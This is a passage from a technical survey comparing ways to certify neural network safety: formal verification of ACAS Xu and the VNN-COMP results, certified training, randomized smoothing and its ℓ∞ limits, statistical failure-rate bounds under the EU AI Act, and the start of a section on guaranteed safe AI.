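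None of these theorems guarantees that training will find the right function. *Sandwich Slice* (2026), a paper on comparing probability distributions, fitted three kinds of 1-Lipschitz function to a known target in a small test problem. Only the GroupSort network both reproduced the target's shape and used nearly all of the permitted slope, averaging 0.995 out of a maximum of 1. On image classification, *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it, which is unusual for neural networks and suggests that the constraint still limits what they can fit in practice.

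## The case for proving properties of a finished network

Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, prefer not to constrain the network's design. They would train it in whatever way suits the task, then use a separate program, a verifier, to prove the properties that matter. The specification can be any relation between inputs and outputs that can be written as formulas. One example is an unchanged label. Others come from the application, such as a requirement that a network never give a certain piece of advice in a certain situation.

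### A specification about aircraft

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of this kind for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system either reports "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can hold its course, or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total and scores each of the five options, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

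One of the ten properties requires that a network never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Written out, the conditions are:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the other aircraft is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- its heading differs from the first aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians, where exactly opposite would be 3.14
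- the first aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the other at 960 or more

Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they checked, in just under eight hours of computing. They left out three networks, which handle cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation would last at least another minute.

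A pilot or a regulator can understand this specification more easily than a norm ball around a photograph. The proof covers every one of the infinitely many encounters that meet the conditions, but those conditions are narrow. At those speeds the two aircraft close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second, so the property concerns only the last moment before they meet. It also doesn't specify which turn the network advises or whether that turn would prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion to settle that.

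The failed proofs were useful too. For one property, the verifier found an encounter with large vertical separation in which a network neither reported "clear of conflict" nor repeated its earlier advice of a weak left turn. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later found acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The specification therefore needed correcting. The verifier ran out of time on a third property, which concerned a single network.

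### Why exact answers take so long

Fixing each ReLU unit as either on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero) makes the network linear, so linear programming, a fast standard method, can check whether any input in the region violates the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one at a time.

Katz and colleagues proved that finding out whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. Part of the proof is easy: anyone who has a violating input can confirm it by running the network once. The harder part translates a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle consists of a list of clauses, each containing three yes-or-no variables or their negations. The task is to choose values that make at least one entry in every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause with entries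 q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if all are false. The maximum is a ReLU, and 1 − q negates an entry. The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. One more ReLU per variable can force the inputs to be 0 or 1, because for x between 0 and 1 the expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

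This result concerns the worst case, and actual networks can be much easier. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' algorithm, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It works with trial values that may temporarily break the rule that a unit's output is the maximum of zero and its input. It repairs these violations one by one and splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough, because the bounds the algorithm derived then determined whether each of the others was on or off. The proofs about head-on encounters took around 1,240 splits per network.

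Z3 and CVC4, two widely used general-purpose logic solvers, settled none of eight simple test properties when given four hours per query, whereas Reluplex settled each within 93 seconds. Reluplex's running time still depended heavily on the size of the region. For one input, proving that the advice stays the same took 6 seconds within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 and four hours within a distance of 0.1.

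### Bounding first, then splitting

Later verifiers begin with a quick-to-compute bound on the network's output and consider separate cases only where the bound doesn't show whether the property holds. The simplest bound comes from interval bound propagation, which works out the lowest and highest values each unit could take, layer by layer.

Take a tiny network whose input x lies between 0 and 1. Two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the output is

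y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The true output is always 0. Interval propagation gives a range of [0, 1] for each hidden unit, so it bounds their difference, y, between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is sound but loose, because the calculation treats the two units as if they varied independently. It allows the first to be 0 while the second is 1, which no value of x can produce. In a deep network, errors of this kind build up from layer to layer.

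Linear relaxation keeps track of the dependency by bounding each unit with a linear function of the input instead of a pair of fixed numbers. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, so y = x − x = 0 and the bound is exact. The method has to approximate only when a unit can be either on or off within the region. Suppose x may range from −1 to 1. The graph of ReLU then lies on or below the straight line (x + 1)/2, which joins its endpoints, and on or above any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1. It follows that

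y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

With α = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1/2, the terms in x cancel, leaving an upper bound of 1/2. The same argument with the units swapped gives a lower bound of −1/2.

Suppose the specification requires y to stay below 0.1. Neither bound proves it, so the verifier splits the region. If x is at least 0, both units are on and y = x − x = 0. If x is at most 0, both are off and y = 0. The property holds in both cases and therefore everywhere. This procedure is called branch and bound. In a larger network, the verifier splits one undecided unit at a time, computes new bounds for each case, drops the cases where the bounds prove the property, and continues with the rest. With enough time, it always determines whether the property holds for a ReLU network, because the splits eventually fix every unit's state, but the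 number of cases can grow exponentially.

The leading verifier of this type is α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. CROWN is its method of linear bounds. The α refers to the slopes, much like the 1/2 chosen above, which the program adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. The β refers to a technique for including the condition that each split adds, such as "this unit is on", in the bound calculation. The program runs efficiently on graphics processors.

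### What verifiers can settle today

VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, compares verifiers on a shared set of queries. The organisers now run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that α,β-CROWN came first of seven tools. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main track, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds each, including those for the property on which Reluplex had run out of time eight years earlier.

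The table gives its results on six of that year's 25 benchmarks. The last two belong to a secondary track.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
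| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |

The overall figure of 95% is high partly because of the sentence classifiers, which have a single hidden layer of 128 units and account for 40% of the main-track queries. Without them, the share of settled queries falls to 92%. All 124 unsettled queries concern image classifiers. These shares are not certified robust accuracy, because a counterexample also counts as a settled query. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, had also made the task harder by removing the images that plain CROWN bounds could certify.

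The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 21 queries about image generators that have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and fewer than two thirds of the queries about vision transformers a thousandth of that size. It also settled all 18 queries about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those queries let only a single pixel change. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, described verification methods as limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of inputs that may vary. Based on the 2025 results, the limit on varying inputs seems harder to overcome.

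Many of the queries concerned properties unrelated to adversarial examples. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. One type of specification requires the estimate to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given ranges, and six of the seven tools settled all 62 queries on these networks. Other queries tested whether a network's plan for an electricity grid keeps violations of physical limits within a tolerance (63 of 69 settled), or whether a drone's controller is stable within a given region (all 80 settled).

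The 2026 competition was larger, with thirteen tools and 3,373 queries in the main track. The time limits add up to 132 hours, an average of about 140 seconds per query. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second. The organisers also introduced a specification format that can relate several runs of one network, or several networks, to each other. Global robustness needs such a format because it compares two arbitrary inputs. In 2017 Katz and colleagues expressed it by joining two copies of a network, which doubles the number of ReLU units, and proved it only for small networks.

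Brau and colleagues write that verification research now concentrates on incomplete methods because complete verification is NP-complete. But Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools in the verification competition are converging on linear bounds combined with branch and bound, which is complete for ReLU networks.

The smaller networks in the competition fit the principle of training first and proving later better than the larger ones do. The α,β-CROWN team proposed vision transformers with only two or three layers and replaced their usual normalisation step with a simpler one. It also gave the object detector YOLOv2 a much smaller core network. For a benchmark on database indexing, the designers trained one large network to replace a tree of networks, because verifiers could not handle the step that chooses between branches. These are reasonable ways to make progress on verifiers,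 but a proof about the simplified network does not carry over to the original.

### Writing a specification for a camera

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because each of its five inputs has a meaning, which lets an engineer express "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on those numbers. A single pixel value has no such meaning, so nobody can express "a pedestrian is in the road" as limits on pixel values. Bensalem and colleagues call the lack of formal specifications for many desired properties a basic obstacle.

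Some VNN-COMP benchmarks get around this by attaching an image generator to the front of the network. One generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The specification requires the estimate to match the original distance, within a small tolerance, across a range of distances and surroundings. Another benchmark does the same for a controller that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. Six of the seven tools settled all 60 queries in 2025.

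Using the generator turns a question about pixels into one about distances and angles, which makes verification much easier because only four or five inputs vary. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. It does not apply to a real camera image with glare or a dirty lens if the generator never learned to produce such images.

### Shaping the network so that the proof succeeds

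Certified training instead trains the network so that bounds requiring little compute are tight. The 2018 defence for handwritten digits by Raghunathan and colleagues was an early example. In the version based on intervals, each training step sends a box of inputs through the network instead of a single image. If a layer has weights W and constants b, the centre c of the box becomes Wc + b, and its half-widths r become |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying ReLU to both ends of every interval gives the box for the next layer. At the output, the training program takes the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest possible score for every rival, and computes the usual loss from those. Gradient descent then reduces this worst-case loss, with each step taking roughly twice the compute of an ordinary one.

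Certified training is attractive because it makes proofs quick. The developers of CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, point out that a single query can otherwise take several days. Their benchmark includes networks produced by two kinds of certified training. The CIFAR-100 classifiers in the table were also trained with CROWN bounds, but more than a third of the queries about them remained unsettled.

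What certified training gives up is some of the network's freedom to fit the task. Half-widths grow with the absolute size of the weights, so training favours small weights and units that stay either on or off throughout the box. It also discourages functions that rely on cancellation. Consider

ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1)

which rises to a peak of 1 at x = 1 and then falls, so a network could use it to detect values near 1. For x between 0.9 and 1.1 the output stays between 0.9 and 1, but the interval method reports 0.7 to 1.1. The loss therefore penalises this useful detector for variation that never occurs. Networks with certified training usually have lower clean accuracy as a result, and the training prepares them for one threat model, the box size and shape that the designer chose.

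### Compared with a built-in Lipschitz bound

The tiny network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) also shows how much tighter verification can be than a Lipschitz bound. Its two layers each have a spectral norm of √2, and multiplying the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, which allows outputs from −2 to 2 when x is between −1 and 1. Intervals narrowed this range to between −1 and 1, linear relaxation to between −1/2 and 1/2, and branch and bound to exactly 0. A verifier can use the actual weights and input region, whereas a Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of inputs. A verifier can also prove statements unrelated to sensitivity, such as the rule about head-on encounters.

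Verification is slow, and each proof covers only one region. Brau and colleagues rule it out for real-time use on networks of interesting size. An image classifier receives pictures that nobody has seen before, and running a verifier on each for 100 seconds, with a fair chance of no answer, would be impractical for most services. A 1-Lipschitz network produces a radius for each picture in the same pass that classifies it. For ACAS Xu the delay hardly matters, because engineers can complete the proof before any aircraft takes off, and the proof then covers every encounter in the region. Verification is therefore most attractive where a few meaningful regions describe the situations that matter.

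Retraining also takes more work under this approach. Bensalem and colleagues describe engineering learned components as a cycle of continual improvement, but a proof about a finished network holds for only one set of weights. When the ACAS Xu developers retrain a network to remove the fault that Reluplex found, they have to prove all its other properties again. A network with orthogonal layers keeps a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 however often it is retrained, although its margins, and so its certified radii, may change.

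## The case for statistical guarantees

Advocates of statistical guarantees run a network many times on random inputs and draw a conclusion that holds with a stated probability. The argument uses only the network's outputs, not its layers, so the network can have any size and design. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) considered it computationally infeasible to reason in any sophisticated way about the decision boundaries of a large network. They certified a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, when no other kind of certified defence worked there. Each of their certificates had at most a 0.1% chance of being false. Advocates prefer that small risk to a perfect proof about a network too weak for the task.

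### Certifying a majority vote

Randomized smoothing starts with any classifier, called the base classifier. To classify a picture, the program makes many copies and adds Gaussian noise to each, which means adding to every pixel value an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels every noisy copy, and the class with the most votes is the smoothed classifier's answer. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, most of the possible noisy copies remain almost as likely as before, so the vote changes only a little.

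Let p_A be the winning class's share of the vote over all possible noise, and p_B the runner-up's share. Cohen and colleagues prove that the winner cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Shares of 0.99 and 0.01 would give 1.16, and shares of 0.6 and 0.4 would give only 0.13.

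The proof uses the worst base classifier that fits the vote shares. Suppose there are two classes, the winner has 90% of the votes, and the attacker moves the picture in some direction. The base classifier that then loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to that direction. To give the winner 90% of the votes, the boundary must lie 1.28σ from the picture, which is 0.64 for σ = 0.5. Moving the picture by 0.64 puts it on the boundary, where half the noise falls on each side and the vote is tied. This is the worst case, so the winner keeps its majority after any smaller move for every base classifier with the same vote shares. No one can improve the formula using the vote shares alone, because the flat-boundary classifier's vote flips just beyond 0.64.

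Nobody knows the true vote shares of a neural network, so the program has to estimate them. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, it used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and then 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on that class's share. The fresh copies are necessary because the class may have won the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then overstate its share. The program assumes that all remaining votes could go to a single rival. If the winner gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius about 0.63. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius would fall to about 0.55. If the lower bound is no higher than one half, the program issues no certificate.

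Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the true share might be slightly below 1, because a class with share p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. At an error probability of 0.001, the lower bound on the share is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which corresponds to 3.8 standard deviations. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. This limit applies even to a base classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, whose true radius is infinite. Ten times as many votes would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

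Certifying larger radii requires more noise, and the base classifier must still classify the noisy pictures correctly. An ordinary network is not trained on such pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures still fell from 67% to 44% as the noise increased from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1.

### Smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) derives the same radius in a way that connects smoothing to Lipschitz-bounded networks. A base classifier can be arbitrarily steep, or even jump from one class to another, but the average of its answers over Gaussian noise changes gradually. When σ is 1, a vote share cannot change by more than √(2/π), or about 0.80, per unit of distance. This limit is an ordinary Lipschitz constant, and it doubles to about 1.6 when σ is 0.5.

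Using that constant directly gives a valid but small radius. In the example, the winner leads by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The winner's share can fall at a rate of 1.6 while the runner-up's rises at the same rate, so the lead might disappear at a distance of 0.8/3.2 = 0.25.

Converting the shares with Φ⁻¹ first improves the bound. The converted share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, which is 2 here. The winner starts at 1.28 and the runner-up at −1.28, and the gap of 2.56 closes at a rate of at most 4, so the bound is again 0.64. The conversion helps because a vote share can change fast only when it is near one half. A winner with 90% of the vote must therefore lose share slowly at first, which a single rate for the unconverted share does not account for.

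Like a Lipschitz-bounded network, a smoothed classifier has a Lipschitz constant that holds for every input, but it doesn't require constrained layers. However, its margin can't be computed exactly and has to be estimated from a sample of votes.

### What smoothing costs

On 2019 graphics cards, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture and 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet picture, since 100 noisy copies are often enough to identify the label the model predicts most often. With 100 copies, however, the program gave no answer for 12% of the test pictures because it could not identify that label with the required confidence. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for 1%.

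An attacker may be able to use these abstentions to stop the system from working. A change just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and a program that draws a limited number of copies will then often decline to answer. The certificate rules out a wrong answer, except with the small probability stated, but it does not rule out an abstention.

The price in confidence is lower than it may seem. Reducing the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of unanimous votes needed for a given radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that their certified accuracy depended little on the error probability they chose. (The theorem does assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not provide.)

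### The limit for ℓ∞ attacks

Gaussian noise gives a Euclidean radius, but many threat models use an ℓ∞ ball. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε are at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from the picture, where d is the number of pixel values. Dividing the Euclidean radius by √d therefore gives a valid ℓ∞ radius. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √d is about 55, so a radius of 0.64 becomes 0.012, or three brightness steps. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same radius becomes 0.0016, less than half a brightness step.

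Researchers often let the attacker change every value by eight brightness steps. Covering that change in the larger picture would require a Euclidean radius of about 12. With 100,000 votes, the radius can be at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is enough noise to hide most of the picture.

Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. In 2020, three groups investigated this for ℓ∞ and related norms, and all three obtained negative results. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent from one pixel value to the next and has the same distribution for all of them. If its standard deviation is σ and the winner has at least half the votes, no one can certify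 an ℓ∞ radius larger than

σ/(2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B)

from the vote shares alone. For a CIFAR-10 picture with σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 0.020. Gaussian noise already achieves 0.012, so the best noise of this kind could not even double the radius.

The proof uses a base classifier that only adds up the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. If each of the d values gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise partly cancels and changes the total by about σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε changes the total by εd, because these changes don't cancel. The attack therefore affects the total as much as the noise does once ε reaches σ/√d, which is tiny for a large image.

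Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius requires more noise as images get larger. For at least 99% of the pixel values, the variance of the noise has to grow in proportion to d, the number of pixel values in the image. They conclude that certifying a Euclidean radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do.

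Cohen and colleagues pointed out that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Suppose each pixel in a picture becomes a four-by-four block. Averaging over each block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ and the Euclidean radius can both be four times as large. But √d also grows by a factor of four, so the ℓ∞ radius, which is the Euclidean radius divided by √d, does not change.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that when the input dimension d is large, no scheme that uses only how often the network assigns each label under random noise can certify useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii beyond the order of 1/√d. This holds even if the scheme adapts the noise to each picture. The theorem would not apply to a method that also used information about the inside of the network, but such a method would lose the main attraction of smoothing, which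 is that it works with any network.

Smoothing can still certify small ℓ∞ radii. In 2019, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* reported better certified ℓ∞ accuracy than any earlier method at a radius of two brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. It obtained these ℓ∞ guarantees by dividing Euclidean radii by √d. For ℓ1, which adds up the changes to all pixel values, Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise certified more pictures than the Laplace noise used in earlier work.

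### Bounding a failure rate

Random trials, which smoothing uses to certify the answer for one picture, can also bound how often a model fails on the inputs it meets in use. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the conditions of use and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, or one in a thousand after 3,000 trials without a failure. The ceiling of 3.8σ in smoothing comes from the same calculation, with an error probability of 0.1% instead of 5%.

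Showing that a failure rate is very low takes an enormous number of trials. To show that a model fails less than once in a billion trials takes about three billion trials without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if one failure occurs. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites an aviation limit of one failure per billion operating hours for safety-critical functions such as flight control. Testing to that limit would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft would have to fly without a break for 34 years.

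A classifier on its own is quicker to test. At 1,000 pictures a second, three billion trials take 35 days. The difficulty is finding three billion pictures that are independent, represent the conditions of use, and have correct labels. Noisy copies of a few thousand photographs are not enough, because they provide little information about scenes that nobody photographed. The bound also applies only to the tested version of the model, and only while the conditions of use stay the same.

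### Robustness for most inputs

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) bound a different rate, the share of inputs that have an adversarial example close by. They draw inputs at random and record the model's confidence in each answer and the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. If every sampled input with a confidence of at least 0.9 is at least 0.02 away from a change of label, they conclude that exceptions are rare among all inputs with that confidence, including unsampled ones.

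The calculation for a run without failures is valid only if the tester fixes the two thresholds in advance, but users would rather choose them after seeing the results. Blohm and colleagues solve this with an ε-net, a sample that contains at least one point from every region whose probability is ε or more. Each pair of thresholds defines a corner region on a chart of confidence against distance, where confidence is high and distance is short. Since all these regions have the same simple shape, the necessary sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, classes or parameters.

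For ε = 0.0001 and a 1% chance of error overall, the method needs 989,534 inputs. It would need about 53,000 for a single pair of thresholds fixed in advance, so choosing the thresholds later takes about 19 times as many inputs. The guarantee covers every confidence level that at least 1% of inputs reach. Of the inputs at or above such a level, fewer than 0.0001/0.01 = 1% can be closer to a change of label than the stated distance.

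The guarantee is only as reliable as the measured distances from inputs to their nearest adversarial examples. For two classifiers of handwritten digits, the larger with 1.7 million parameters, Blohm and colleagues used a verification tool, which never overestimates the distance. The tool was slow, so they settled for a sample of 31,635 inputs and a guarantee of 5% instead of 1%. For the CIFAR-10 networks, which had up to 9.5 million parameters, they used a gradient attack, which may overestimate the distance. A guarantee based on an attack covers only the adversarial examples that the attack can find.

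Blohm and colleagues checked their guarantees on previously unused test pictures, and 211 of 230 runs were consistent with them. In the worst case, the violation rate was 1.7%, above the guaranteed maximum of 1%. The researchers suggest that their sampling may be partly responsible. The theory requires independent draws from the real data, but they had to make most of their inputs by adding Gaussian noise to existing pictures.

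They also prove a weaker bound for when the two distributions differ. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The bound then rises from ε/0.01 to (ε + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ). If Λ is only 0.001, the bound rises from 1% to 12%, and at 0.005 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Few people who test image classifiers could show that their sample is that close to the inputs the model will receive in use.

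### An official limit and a black-box test

Levy and Perl want regulators to adopt failure-rate bounds. They argue that current laws require high-risk AI systems to be safe enough but give no number for "enough" and no way to measure it. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and an operating domain, including the kinds of disturbance the system must tolerate. The developer then runs a statistical test on the finished system. The system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the authority's limit.

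The division of labour is the most convincing part of the proposal. How many failures society should accept is a value judgement, and developers often make it without telling anyone. Publishing a limit would require the authority to justify its choice. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights, so an independent laboratory could repeat it and overturn a certificate. After an update, the laboratory would only have to test a new sample and compare the result with the same limit.

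Levy and Perl use two existing tools for the test. The first, RoMA, creates many randomly disturbed versions of one input and records the highest score the model gives to any wrong class for each version. It then checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, transforming them if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong class would score above a chosen threshold. The second, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of one category and adds a margin for sampling error.

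Assuming a bell curve greatly reduces the sampling RoMA needs, because RoMA can then estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in the sample, but this assumption is also the weakest step. A failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean, far beyond anything in a sample of a few thousand, so a goodness-of-fit test on that sample can't confirm that the curve is right that far out. Levy and Perl concede that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the scores sometimes don't follow a bell curve, as with language models and typing errors. They also report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer on the small aircraft networks of ACAS Xu, which is good evidence for estimates of a few per cent but little evidence for estimates of one in a billion.

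Their example is an automatic emergency braking system, to which they apply the aviation limit of one failure per billion hours. They divide this limit into budgets for glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. A condition present in one hour out of a thousand could then have a failure rate up to a thousand times the overall limit if it used the whole budget. The example illustrates the procedure but includes no measured failure rate, and they compare a limit per hour with a failure probability per disturbed image. A camera takes many images in an hour, so a real test would have to convert between the two.

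The margin for sampling error is a further obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how much a sample's average can differ from the true average. To keep the error below one in a billion with 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ inputs, whereas a plain count with no failures would need 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, but at this limit it makes the test impossible to carry out. A limit of one in a hundred requires about 23,000 inputs, which is practical.

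### When the inputs come from an attacker

RoMA treats failures as random events, as aviation engineers do, and deliberately makes no claim about attackers who search for weaknesses. Any bound on a failure rate has this limitation, because the probability is taken over the inputs that the system meets in ordinary use, and an attacker does not draw inputs from that distribution. Suppose a model fails only on a small set of pictures that ordinary use produces once in ten billion times. It would probably pass three billion random trials, and the resulting bound would be true. But an attacker who finds one of those pictures can submit it repeatedly, and the model will fail every time. According to Brau and colleagues, adversarial examples also rarely occur by chance unless the disturbance is large.

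The only source of chance in a smoothing certificate is the noise that the program draws. The attacker can choose any picture and any change to it, but must choose before the program draws the noise and cannot control the draw. The chance of a false certificate is therefore at most 0.1% for any picture the attacker chooses. Someone who submits thousands of pictures may eventually get a false certificate from an unlucky draw, but the operator can counter this by lowering the error probability.

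This protection applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote among the base classifier's labels for noisy copies of a picture. A base classifier that labels 90% of the copies correctly may still have an adversarial example right next to the original picture. The smoothed classifier has none within the certified radius, because a change that small cannot shift enough votes to change the result. An operator who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base classifier to save computing time loses the guarantee.

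Blohm and colleagues' guarantee lies between these two. For most inputs in ordinary use, it ensures that no small change, even a malicious one, will alter the model's output, provided a verification tool measured the distances. But an attacker can look for the 1% of inputs the guarantee leaves out, or submit a picture unlike anything in the data.

The difference has legal consequences in the European Union. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Levy and Perl point out that the Act does not specify what form the evidence should take, and they offer their certificate for this purpose. A failure-rate bound could support claims about accuracy and robustness to ordinary faults. However, the article's cybersecurity duties also cover adversarial examples, and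 a test that excludes attackers provides no evidence about those. A developer would need other evidence, such as a smoothing certificate or a proof.

Developers have more time to prepare than Levy and Perl expected when they described the Act as moving into full enforcement during 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Levy and Perl know of no major jurisdiction that has set a numerical limit on failures, so a developer who bounds a failure rate today must also decide what rate is acceptable.

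## The case for certifying the whole system in its environment

The certificates for ACAS Xu rule out certain bad advice, but they don't show that two aircraft won't collide. Some researchers think safety certificates should cover such effects in the world as well as a network's outputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general framework for certificates of this kind. The group of seventeen includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Clark Barrett, a co-creator of Reluplex.

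A safety property can relate a network's inputs to its outputs or to outcomes in its environment. "The label stays the same" relates inputs to outputs, so one can prove it by examining the network alone. Proving that "the drone never touches the ceiling", or even stating it precisely, requires a description of how the drone moves, because this property concerns an outcome.

Specifications can be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixel values, but a mathematical model of the street can give each person and car a position. A specification for a whole car can therefore require it to stay at least a metre away from every person. A proof that the car meets this specification still has to assume something about the errors of the neural network that processes its camera images, for example that the network locates each pedestrian to within half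 a metre, and someone must justify that assumption.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

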